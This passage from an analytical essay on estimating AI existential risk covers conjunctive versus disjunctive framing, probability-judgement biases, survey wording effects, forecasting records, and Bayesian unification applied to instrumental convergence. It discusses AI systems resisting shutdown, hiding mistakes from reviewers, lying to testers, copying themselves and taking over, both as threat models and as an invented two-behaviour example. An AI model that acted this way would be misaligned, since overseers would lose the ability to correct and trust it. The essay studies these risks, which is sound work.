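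No one has decades of failure records from which to estimate a beta factor for AI safeguards. Dung and Mai instead compared seven alignment techniques with seven general ways such techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the failures are shared. One of the seven is unwillingness to sacrifice something, usually performance, for safety. This could cause techniques to fail even if they have nothing technical in common.

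### One risk as a list and as a chain

If survival requires several things to go right, catastrophe follows when any one of them goes wrong. The same facts can therefore be presented as a chain of conditions that must all hold for survival, or as a list of failures that would each cause catastrophe.

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, uses this point to correct readers who thought he was predicting an improbable sequence of disasters. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) He argues that survival requires many things to go right. World conditions have to allow some use of AGI that prevents others from destroying everything, and at least one leading organisation has to know of it and have time to carry it out. Researchers have to see every lethal technical problem early enough to solve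 it. The organisation has to tell real solutions from fake ones, notice warning signs and keep its technology from leaking. Soares puts the chance of ruin from misalignment alone above 90% within our lifetimes.

He raises the objection that these conditions are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. He concludes that adding more problems to the list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. This limit holds exactly only if a competent humanity would be certain to solve every problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity is competent, and the list has ten problems. If competence means a 99% chance of solving each problem, the competent case adds about 18 percentage points to the chance of survival. If it means a 90% chance, the competent case adds only about 7, and more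 problems would reduce that further.

Soares also concedes that some items can substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation. A commenter pointed out that the list leaves out a premise, that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. Without it, a failure on the list is not enough for ruin. One defender supplied the premise by arguing that human intelligence is easy to surpass, citing AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook 2,500 years of human Go play after about three days of practice against itself. That may be right, but each failure on the list then leads to catastrophe only if somebody builds such a system and it can defeat humanity.

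Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round. They list four ways humanity might survive the next few thousand years, and catastrophe happens only if all four fail:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make it that powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
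- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

They then calculate the risk for several imaginary people. Each percentage is the chance that a story succeeds if the ones to its left have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
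| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly calls this the ratio between their chances of survival, which are 34% and 99.99% and so differ by a factor of about three. Both ratios come from the same two columns of guesses, so a writer can make the disagreement look enormous or modest by choosing which ratio to report.

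Cappelen and colleagues think that the strong optimist's position is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, then alignment and oversight together must have more than a 75% chance to keep the risk below 5%. A technical plateau has become much harder to defend as AI has improved. Ruling it out while keeping the moderate optimist's other figures gives a risk of 12.5%.

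When every probability is near 50%, the estimated risk depends heavily on the framing. Four survival stories at 50% each, any one of which is enough, give a 6.25% chance of destruction, while four conditions that must all hold for survival, in the style of Soares, give 93.75% at the same odds. Neither framing is neutral, and the choice between them depends on whether, for example, good oversight could save humanity after alignment had failed. If it could, alignment and oversight both belong on a list of survival stories. If no one could oversee a misaligned system far more capable than its overseers, alignment is a necessary condition, and listing oversight as a further chance of survival understates the risk.

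Cappelen and colleagues' conditional probabilities should already allow for dependence between the layers, but people can easily allow too little. If you know only that the four layers are equally reliable, and their common chance of failing could equally be anything from 0% to 100%, the average chance that all four fail is 20%. This is higher than the 6.25% you get from four independent 50% chances, because the cases in which every layer is weak raise the average so much. Grossi (2025) likewise argues in *What are the odds?* that, given how the layers are related, someone with no reason to favour any outcome should put the risk higher than it first appears.

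### Bounds from both sides

Any such list may be incomplete. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, points out that leaving out a survival story makes the risk look too high, while leaving out a destruction story makes it look too low. His example of a missing survival story is a world with many superhuman systems, some of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Defining oversight broadly enough to include this case doesn't help if nobody had the case in mind when estimating the probability of oversight. Adding an entry for "everything else" doesn't help either, because an estimator can't judge the probability of stories nobody has thought of.

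Dung proposes using both methods, with survival stories giving an upper bound on the risk and destruction stories a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong. For example, the previous section's updated version of Carlsmith's argument gives about 10% by 2070, but the moderate optimist's four survival stories give 6.25% over thousands of years. This conflict could be partly because Cappelen and colleagues don't count the loss of political control to AI as destruction if people keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives, whereas Carlsmith counts a permanent loss of power.

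In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound and are happy to add a fifth story for a world with many AI systems, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. They say that if you list the obvious reasons a friend might miss your party, the real reason is probably on your list. That works for parties because people have been to many, but it's much less clear that anyone knows the usual ways a civilisation survives the arrival of superhuman AI.

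The upper bound also requires each survival story to be enough for survival. In the same replies, Cappelen and colleagues observe that the US and China could fall into a nuclear conflict over an AI race without ever building powerful AI. The technical plateau story would then be true, but humanity might still be destroyed. So an estimate from survival stories can be too low as well as too high, and it can safely be called an upper bound only for the kinds of catastrophe that the stories would prevent. The lower bound requires that nobody has overestimated the probabilities of the steps in the destruction stories.

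### What a list does to judgement

Psychologists have found several ways in which the description of an event changes its apparent probability without any change in the evidence.

The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a single, outspoken woman who had been deeply concerned with social justice as a student. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 participants at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance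 of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together, even though both can't happen unless the suspension does.

A detailed failure story is a conjunction of this kind. The forecasters saw the invasion as a reason for the suspension, and readers can see a stolen model or a panicking government as a reason for a catastrophe. The detail that makes a story testable can therefore also make it seem more likely, when it should make it seem less likely.

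Splitting an event into cases has a similar effect. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler reported Stanford students' estimates of how likely different causes of death were. On average, the students gave natural causes 58%. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. The figure for unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when the students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. More than nine in ten deaths are natural, so splitting made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes much less accurate.

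The study most directly relevant to pluralist cases is *Fault Trees* (1978) by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, and theirs showed why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch. Those who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 7.8%. Others saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, which the first group had given a total of 39%. They should have added that 39% to "all other problems", raising it to about 47%, but they gave it only 14%. A second shortened tree left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine faults. This should have raised the last branch to 61%, but people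 gave it 23%. Professional mechanics were also insensitive to missing branches. In another experiment, people judged a branch to be more important when it was split into two.

These participants were dividing up failures that had already happened, so their figures had to add up to 100%. Someone judging failure stories about AI has no fixed total and could make larger errors. The two effects still suggest that a pluralist can raise readers' estimates by dividing four stories into twelve, and that a sceptic can lower them by leaving out half the stories, since readers will mostly not notice the gap. With a list of survival stories, dividing them would lower the estimated risk and leaving some out would raise it.

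Even careful estimators can make a counterpart of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which small overestimates of each story produce a large overestimate of the total. If twenty independent stories each have a true probability of 1%, the probability that at least one comes true is about 18%. An estimator who finds 1% uncomfortably low and writes 3% for each gets about 46%. Comparing the result with a direct estimate of the total helps here too. So does having a second person write a list before seeing the first one.

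### A survey in which the narrower question drew the higher answer

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers seem to show the same effect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results for two questions. The broader one was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The narrower one was about the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause this outcome. Any catastrophe covered by the narrower question is also covered by the broader one, so the narrower probability can't be higher.

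In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 5% for the broader question and 10% for the narrower one. The mean was also lower for the broader question, at 15.7% compared with 20.5% in 2022, and 16.2% compared with 19.4% in 2023. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the broader question and 661 the narrower one. The gap between that year's means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

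No respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. Medians also exaggerate the gap somewhat, since people tend to answer in round numbers and there are few of those between 5% and 10%. But when a third version added "within the next 100 years" to the broader question, the median was still 5% and the mean was slightly lower, at 14.4%, as it should be for a narrower event. Naming a mechanism also narrows the event, yet it raised the average answer. A plausible reason is that "inability to control" brings a story to mind and "AI advances" doesn't, although the survey did not test this.

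The paper also cites a related study that found a much larger effect. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw example odds of other rare events. A few words in the question could account for the difference between a median of 5% and one of 10%, so it is misleading to quote any of these medians as "what experts think" without the question's wording.

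### People with one big idea and people with many

If the risk is this hard to describe reliably, one might hope to judge the forecasters instead. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck in the 1980s by the fundamental disagreements among respected analysts about the cold war. Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). These experts made more than 82,000 probability estimates, typically by dividing 100% among three outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

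Tetlock gave the experts a questionnaire about their style of thinking and used it to place them between hedgehogs and foxes, two types named after an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many things and are more willing to qualify or change their views. The foxes were better calibrated, and the hedgehogs did worst on long-range predictions within their own specialities. Even the foxes didn't beat simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

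Tetlock scored people, not arguments, so his results do not by themselves favor pluralist cases. Someone who derives twenty failure stories from one unexamined assumption is still a hedgehog, and a fox might consider many arguments and conclude that one mechanism accounts for most of the danger. The foxes also had a weakness that bears directly on failure stories. When Tetlock had experts imagine various futures in detail, they gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%, and the foxes inflated theirs more than the hedgehogs did.

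Specialists did better in a more recent comparison. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of developments. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 was higher than most, but AI had reached 94% by September.

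The specialists were more accurate only in relative terms. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, and Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026. Accuracy also varied with the period. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at 32 milestones that AI scientists had predicted in 2016 and judged that, overall, they had got the pace about right. Todd attributes his own errors partly to often forecasting something halfway between the faster and slower trends, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last. Generalists who expected the acceleration to fade were wrong about AI, though the same expectation is right in many other subjects.

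Neither result shows who is right about catastrophe. Tetlock's questions were resolved within years, and there were enough of them to separate skill from luck, whereas estimates of existential catastrophe depend largely on conditional questions about unprecedented events. AI forecasters won't settle the matter soon either. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this success carries over to other kinds, including conditional forecasts.

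Todd's comparison covers forecasts of how fast AI improves and how much it earns. It gives reason to distrust the superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's first two premises, feasibility and incentives, but those medians were already high. Setting both to 100% raises the product of all six medians only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Nearly all of the difference between the superforecasters' estimate and Carlsmith's comes from the last three premises (damage, disempowerment and catastrophe), and Todd scored no forecasts that tested those.

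## Judging whether a unifying explanation is more likely to be true

People often judge a threat model by how well it fits together, because there is no record of past forecasts to test the later steps of these arguments. Instrumental convergence does well by this standard. A single process would explain why one AI system resists shutdown, another copies itself to a different server and a third lies to its testers. Philosophers of science call it unification when one hypothesis explains several apparently separate facts. They have long disagreed about whether unification makes a hypothesis more likely to be true, and nearly all their examples come from sciences in which people had already observed the facts being explained.

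### Consilience

The nineteenth-century polymath William Whewell thought a theory did well if it predicted new facts of the kind it was designed to explain, and better if it also explained facts of a different kind. He called the second achievement consilience. His main example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*, was Newton's theory of gravity. The theory explained the motions of planets, Jupiter's moons and falling bodies by the same force, and then explained the tides without any new assumption. It also explained the precession of the equinoxes, a slow turning of the Earth's axis that seemed unrelated to planetary orbits. Whewell wrote in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1840) that this agreement gave the theory "a stamp of truth beyond the power of ingenuity to counterfeit".

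The new facts support the theory this strongly only if it fits them without alteration. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by supposing that materials release a substance called phlogiston. When careful weighing became routine, the theory had difficulty explaining the measured weights, and some of its defenders proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. The theory then covered both combustion and weight, but only because they had altered it to fit the measurements.

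Whewell knew of no case in which consilience had supported a theory that turned out to be false, but his two favourite examples both proved partly wrong. Newton's theory gives a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury, and general relativity has replaced it. The wave theory of light had the waves travelling through an ether that physicists later abandoned. Both theories still contained a great deal of truth, so consilience is good evidence that a theory has got something right. It is weaker evidence that the theory will hold in conditions far from any that people have checked. An argument about AI systems much more capable than today's depends on its theory holding in such conditions.

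### Understanding and truth

Michael Friedman's *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974) argues that unification helps us understand the world by reducing the number of facts we have to accept without explanation, as when physicists derive several separate laws about gases from the motion of molecules. Philip Kitcher, in work that culminated in a 1989 essay, counts patterns of argument instead of unexplained facts. On his view, we understand more when we can derive many conclusions using the same few patterns.

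Neither account shows that a theory which helps us in this way is more likely to be true. People who are too eager for unity may also impose artificial structure on the world. Roland discusses this worry in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier* and finds Kitcher's answer to it unsatisfactory.

In *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, Myrvold (2016) thinks that people confuse whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing with whether it is credible. If instrumental convergence would explain a great deal about advanced AI, that is a reason to fund research on it, because knowing whether it is true would be so useful, but it is not yet a reason to consider it more probable. Harp and Khalifa, in *Why Pursue Unification?*, dispute even the advice about research, denying that scientists should pursue unified theories wherever they can.

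### Myrvold's measure

Myrvold thinks that one kind of unification makes a hypothesis more credible. In *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), he describes a hypothesis as unifying in this way if it makes seemingly independent facts informative about one another.

An example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy and Copernicus's. Seen from the Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn sometimes stop and move backwards, always when they are opposite the sun. In Ptolemy's system, each planet travels on a small circle whose centre travels on a larger one around the Earth. The timing of every small circle matches the sun's motion, though nothing in the system connects them. In Copernicus's system, the planets appear to move backwards because we watch them from a moving Earth. Anyone who knows how long Mars and the Earth take to go round the sun can work out when Mars will seem to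 reverse. Connecting the motions in this way is different from having fewer parts. By Thomas Kuhn's count, which Myrvold quotes, both finished systems used more than thirty circles.

Myrvold measures how informative two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, are about each other if a hypothesis h is true:

I(E₁, E₂ | h) = log₂ [ P(E₁ and E₂ | h) / (P(E₁ | h) × P(E₂ | h)) ].

This is zero if the two are independent given h, and positive if either makes the other more likely. When a hypothesis increases it, he calls this mutual information unification.

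Let the support that evidence gives h be the logarithm, to base 2, of the factor by which it multiplies the odds on h. One unit of support doubles the odds, two units quadruple them, and so on. Then

support from both = support from E₁ + support from E₂ + [I(E₁, E₂ | h) − I(E₁, E₂ | not h)].

The term in square brackets is the contribution of unification. It follows exactly from the rules of probability, without assuming that nature is simple. Myrvold proves a similar result for the change in the probability of h instead of its odds, and both results extend to any number of pieces of evidence.

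Two identical sequences of coin flips, both HHHTTHTHHT, illustrate the unification term. Either somebody flipped one fair coin ten times and reported the results twice, or somebody flipped two fair coins ten times each. Neither sequence alone favours either hypothesis, because any particular sequence of ten flips has a probability of 1 in 1,024 under both. But given the first sequence, the second is certain if there was one coin and has a probability of 1 in 1,024 if there were two, so the pair favours one coin by 1,024 to 1. In the formula, the separate supports are both zero and the unification term is 10, which corresponds to a factor of 2¹⁰. Someone who began with even odds should now be 99.9% sure that there was one coin.

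*Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification* (Blanchard 2018) describes a 1979 discovery in astronomy that has the same structure. Astronomers saw two images of quasars, which are extremely bright and distant objects, with matching spectra. The match would be an extraordinary coincidence if there were two quasars, but it was to be expected if there was only one and the gravity of something massive in between had bent its light into two images. Astronomers later found the cluster of galaxies responsible.

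### Coincidences and common origins

The one-coin hypothesis gives the two sequences a common origin, which most people would say makes it better. Myrvold calls this common-origin unification and denies that it adds any support of its own. The philosopher Marc Lange had objected in 2004 that Myrvold's measure rewards the wrong thing. A third hypothesis could be that somebody flipped two fair coins and they happened to land the same way every time. This also makes each sequence a perfect guide to the other, so it gets the same factor of 1,024, although it explains nothing. Lange's own example compared Einstein's proposal that light comes in discrete quanta with the proposal that light behaves as if it did by coincidence.

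Myrvold replies that the coincidence hypothesis does get the same boost, but starts from a much lower probability. Before anyone sees the sequences, two coins that match on all ten flips are 1,024 times less probable than two coins with no such condition. The boost only makes the coincidence hypothesis as probable as the ordinary two-coin hypothesis, and both end up far less probable than the one-coin hypothesis. Its low initial probability already counts against the coincidence hypothesis, so no separate rule in favour of explanations is needed.

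Lange also pointed out that a hypothesis can supply a common origin without making one piece of evidence more informative about another. In Blanchard's version of the case, a patient called Jones has pleuritis (an inflammation around the lungs) and a rash across the cheeks. Lupus would cause both. Jones might instead have both flu, which causes only the pleuritis, and Bloom's syndrome, which causes only the rash. If Jones has lupus, a doctor learns nothing more about the pleuritis from the rash, so Myrvold's unification term doesn't favour lupus, even though lupus seems the better diagnosis.

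Blanchard attributes the unifying explanation's advantage to the starting probabilities. Suppose that each of the three diseases affects one person in a hundred, and that each causes its symptoms equally reliably. If flu and Bloom's syndrome are independent, one person in 10,000 has both, so lupus is a hundred times more likely than the pair. This follows from probability alone, without any added preference for unifying explanations. Myrvold accepts the arithmetic but warns against turning it into a rule. If lupus affected only one person in a million, and flu and Bloom's syndrome remained as common, the pair would be a hundred times more likely than lupus.

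The judgment therefore depends heavily on what people believe before they look at the evidence. Ptolemy knew that the planets' motions were linked to the sun's, but he accepted a physics in which the Earth couldn't move, so he could reasonably think a unifying theory improbable. *Bayesian Unification and Dark Matter* describes a current case, in which cosmologists and astronomers start from different assumptions and assign different probabilities to dark matter.

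### When finding a single explanation is surprising

Myrvold counts only the facts a theory is about as evidence. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid (2025) argue in *Unification and Surprise* that the discovery that a unified theory exists may also be evidence. Most collections of unrelated facts don't have a single scientific explanation. If you had good reason to expect none in a particular case and somebody finds one, the best explanation for the discovery may be that the true theory is unified.

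Let t be the probability, before the discovery, that the right theory of some subject is unified. Let s be the probability that a unified theory fitting the known facts would exist even if the right theory were not unified. In a simplified form of the model that Castellani and colleagues use, the probability that the right theory is unified, once somebody has found a unified theory, becomes

t / (t + (1 − t) × s).

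In their example, the initial probability that the true theory is unified (t) is 2/11, or about 18%. If a unified theory was bound to exist even if the true one wasn't unified (s = 1), finding one leaves the probability at 18%. If there was only a one in ten chance of that (s = 0.1), finding one raises it to 69%. The particular theory found then has a probability of 66%, slightly less because another unified theory might be the right one.

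They also apply the formula to grand unification in particle physics, the idea that three of the fundamental forces are aspects of one. Only about 3% of the possible sets of particles would fit such a theory, and the known particles do fit. This raises the probability of grand unification from 3% to about 49%. Experiments later ruled out the simplest version, which predicted that protons would decay faster than they do. Finding a unified theory can therefore make it more likely that some unified theory is right without showing which one.

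Conspiracy theories are the test case for any account of this kind. Believers often argue that a theory must have something to it because it connects so many events. Castellani and colleagues say this surprises believers because they underestimate how easy such theories are to build. Someone who can invent secret meetings and treat missing evidence as proof of a cover-up can connect almost any set of events. So s is close to 1, and the fact that someone built the theory is almost no evidence that it is true. Respectable theories can have the same weakness. For decades, archaeologists and linguists tried to explain the spread of the Indo-European languages by a single process, either the expansion of farming from Anatolia or the rise of horse riding on the steppe. They had so few facts to constrain them that capable scholars could be expected to find a unified story, and recent genetic evidence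 suggests a more complicated history.

Their model requires an estimate of s, and people who disagree about a theory will usually disagree about that too. Castellani and colleagues also concede that someone could reach the same final probability by starting with a stronger preference for unity. But their question is still useful for judging a threat model. How hard would it have been to find one story that covers these worries if no single process were behind them?

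Fitting the various worries about AI to instrumental convergence was probably not very hard. "Power" covers money, information, allies, computing and survival, so some route through power can connect most things that an AI system might do wrong. The same worries also fit the claim that developers can't control what training produces, and many of them fit the claim that competition makes developers careless. This is a reason to doubt the inference from "one story fits" to "this story is right", though it does not show that instrumental convergence is false. The argument would gain much more from a prediction that was hard to make fit the evidence, such as how often systems trained for one purpose would resist correction, and under which conditions they would stop.

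### An illustration with two behaviours

The following figures are invented. The developers of a new AI system worry that it may hide its mistakes from reviewers and that it may try to stop people from shutting it down. Before any tests, they give each behaviour a probability of 0.5. They have two hypotheses:

- **Shared cause.** Training sometimes produces a general disposition to treat human correction as an obstacle, and this disposition lies behind both behaviours. The probability of seeing both is 0.45.
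- **Separate causes.** Different parts of the training produce the two behaviours independently. The probability of seeing both is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

Neither behaviour alone favours either hypothesis. If the developers see both, the evidence favours the shared cause by 0.45 to 0.25, or 1.8 to 1, and all of that support comes from Myrvold's unification term. If the two hypotheses started at even odds, the shared cause now has a probability of 1.8/2.8, or about 64%. The support is modest, and far weaker than the 1,024 to 1 in the coin example, because two yes-or-no observations can agree by luck much more easily than two sequences of ten flips.

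The hypotheses also differ about the other possible results.

| What the developers see | Probability if the cause is shared | Probability if the causes are separate | Shared cause, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both behaviours | 0.45 | 0.25 | 64% |
| Exactly one | 0.10 | 0.50 | 17% |
| Neither | 0.45 | 0.25 | 64% |

Seeing neither behaviour supports a shared cause as strongly as seeing both does, although seeing neither is much more reassuring. Evidence that dangerous behaviours share a cause is therefore not the same as evidence of danger. As with linked failure stories, a shared cause can even make it less likely that any of the behaviours occurs. Here, the chance of at least one is 55% if they share a cause and 75% if they don't.

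The 0.45 could arise if half of all systems trained like this have the disposition, those with it show each behaviour about 95% of the time, and those without it show each about 5% of the time. As with Jones's lupus, one behaviour is evidence of the other only until the developers know whether the system has the disposition. So the claim that a single disposition would produce both behaviours is separate from the claim that this system has that disposition, and the evidence for each is different. A single-mechanism argument for catastrophe depends on both claims being true.

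### Events that have not happened yet

The gain from 50% to 64% depends on having observed both behaviours. A hypothesis gains no support from connecting events that nobody has observed. Suppose an astrologer announces that the position of Saturn will cause a war, a stock market crash and an epidemic next year. The theory unifies all three, but that doesn't support it before they happen, and anyone could invent a rival theory that makes the same predictions. When a proponent of instrumental convergence says that it explains why future AI systems would escape, deceive people, gather resources and take control, only the behaviours we have already observed can count as evidence, and the rest are predictions, however well they fit together.

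Unification does affect what an early observation implies about a later event. In the illustration, a developer who has seen one behaviour and still gives the two hypotheses even odds should put the probability of the other behaviour at 70%, the average of 90% if the cause is shared and 50% if it isn't. Someone who began by giving the shared cause only 10% should say 54%. If the second behaviour is minor, they can wait and see who was right. If it is a takeover, the observation would come too late to use, so they have to argue from their starting probabilities and from milder behaviours. Extrapolating from milder behaviours also requires assuming that a disposition seen when little is at stake would operate in the same way when the system could succeed. That kind of assumption can fail, as it did when Newton's theory was extended from most of the planets to Mercury.

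People sometimes defend a single mechanism because one assumption is easier to believe than many, but this would favour the single mechanism only if several of the predicted failures had already happened and each otherwise needed its own explanation. Diagnosis can meet that condition. If Jones has two symptoms that lupus would explain, a doctor who rejects lupus has to suppose that Jones has both flu and Bloom's syndrome, which is improbable. The predicted AI catastrophes have not all occurred, and a pluralist needs only one failure story to come true, so the improbability of all of them together is no objection to a pluralist case.

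### Subjects without a single governing law

A pluralist can also deny that we should expect unity. Philosophers still ask whether unity belongs to reality or to the way we think about it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Unity of Science*). Nancy Cartwright argues in *The Dappled World* (1999) that even the laws of physics hold only in particular arrangements, which are common in laboratories and rare outside them. In an example she takes from Otto Neurath, the wind catches a banknote in a square in Vienna. Newtonian mechanics predicts the path of a falling coin very well, but no physicist can predict where the banknote will land. Cartwright thinks most people go beyond the evidence when they assume that a force law also covers the banknote, only with complications. That evidence comes almost entirely from cases more like the coin.

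Sandra Mitchell makes a less radical argument about biology in *Biological Complexity and Integrative Pluralism* (2003). Biologists have several models of how honeybees divide up the colony's work, based on genetic differences between workers, on learning, or on where in the nest each bee is. Mitchell thinks more than one of these models can be true, because each describes what one cause would do if it acted alone. In a real colony several causes may act together, and the mixture can differ between species because their evolutionary histories differ.

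AI systems resemble the bees in some respects, since they are products of particular histories, including the text they learned from, the tasks their developers rewarded and what customers wanted. But the theory of natural selection unifies biology very successfully, explaining fossils, useless organs and the similarity between a bat's wing and a human hand. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also appeals to selection, because developers keep the systems that get results. However, natural selection explains very different outcomes, and a biologist who knew only the theory couldn't have predicted how honeybees divide their work. Similarly, one process can govern how AI systems develop without determining whether they will seek power, fail in many different ways or do neither.

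An explanation can be more likely than any other and still probably be wrong. Some cases of Parkinson's disease come from inherited mutations, some follow exposure to a poison, and many have no known cause. A doctor who always named the most common known cause might be wrong most of the time, even if that was the best single explanation available. Similarly, if someone gives instrumental convergence a 40% chance of being the main source of danger from AI, and six other sources 10% each, then instrumental convergence is four times as likely as any other source, but there is still a 60% chance that the main danger lies elsewhere.

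Cartwright and Mitchell do not directly support any particular failure story. If AI has no single governing law, each story needs its own evidence, and a pluralist who merely points to the world's complexity hasn't supplied any.

### When several arguments agree

Pluralists often say their conclusion is safer because many different arguments lead to it. The biologist Richard Levins defended a version of this idea in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every model of a living population simplifies it in some false way, so Levins proposed building several models that simplify in different ways and trusting the results they share. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and philosophers now call the method robustness analysis. For example, three quite different models all predicted that species in an uncertain environment would evolve to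 tolerate a broad range of conditions.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between false models need not be evidence that their shared conclusion is true. If one of the models were true, anything they all implied would also be true, but Levins himself said that all of his models were false. Their agreement might come from a shared assumption rather than from any fact about the species.

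A shared mistaken assumption limits how much evidence agreeing arguments can provide. Suppose that each of several arguments is certain to indicate danger if there is one, and has a 50% chance of doing so if there isn't. If the arguments are independent, three that all indicate danger favour it by 8 to 1, and ten favour it by 1,024 to 1, as with the coins. Now suppose that each argument is still wrong half the time when there is no danger, but that in 10% of no-danger cases a shared mistaken assumption makes all of them wrong together. Three arguments then favour danger by only about 5.6 to 1 and ten by just under 10 to 1, and adding more arguments of the same kind can never raise the ratio above 10 to 1.

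Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) gives what is probably the best answer to Orzack and Sober. A new method adds support if it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier results, even if it is not independent of the earlier methods in every way. It can rule out the rival because the favoured hypothesis predicts that the result will persist and the rival predicts that it will disappear. In 1827, for example, the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen jiggling in water. The particles might have been alive, so he tried ground-up minerals, which jiggled too. Evaporation might have been stirring the water, so he enclosed drops of it in oil, and the movement continued. Testing many more kinds of pollen would have done much less to exclude either explanation.

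Researchers can use the same approach to test an AI system that resists shutdown. The system may be acting out science fiction, or it may be following instructions to finish a task at any cost. Repeating the test with a hundred different tasks would not test either explanation if every set of instructions still demanded completion. Researchers would learn more from one test without that demand. If the system still resisted, the instructions could not be the whole explanation, but science fiction could still be.

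Arguments can be compared in the same way. Bostrom's informal reasoning, Turner and colleagues' theorem, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about which plans work all support the claim that AI systems will tend to seek power. They differ in useful ways. For instance, the argument about plans doesn't count reward functions, so it removes the suspicion that the conclusion is only a product of how the theorem counts them. But all three assume that a capable system chooses what to do largely by what it will bring about. If capable systems turn out to act mainly from trained habits, all three arguments lose most of their force, and their agreement is no evidence against that possibility.

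The scenario in which people gradually hand decisions over to AI doesn't rely on this assumption, so it adds support for the conclusion that humanity could lose control of its future, but not for the conclusion that AI systems will seek power. Writers on both sides should identify which conclusion their arguments share before counting the arguments.

The precision of the agreement also matters. The physicist Jean Perrin argued for the existence of atoms from 13 different phenomena, a case Myrvold uses as an example of unification. If atoms exist, each phenomenon provides a way to estimate Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. The estimates agreed closely. If matter were continuous, there would be no reason for 13 methods to give nearly the same number. Arguments about AI usually share only the conclusion that it is dangerous, which they could share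 by accident or because their authors have read one another.

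## Comparing the record of accident research

Accident researchers have argued about single and multiple causes for more than a century. They have many accidents to study; *Measuring Failures Proneness* cites an International Labour Organization estimate of over 315 million workplace accidents a year. An accident model is a general theory of how accidents happen, used to investigate and prevent them. In the usual account, early models attributed accidents to a single cause, most often the worker, and later models led investigators to look for many causes. If that account were complete, it would count in favour of pluralist threat models.

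### Accident proneness

During the First World War, the British government became concerned about injuries in its munitions factories. Major Greenwood (Major was his first name) and Hilda Woods studied the records of women who worked there. They reported in 1919 that accidents were spread among the workers more unevenly than chance would predict. Haight (2001), in *Accident Proneness*, gives the figures for 647 women who made six-inch shells, covering about five weeks in early 1918.

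| Accidents per woman | Women observed | Women expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 |
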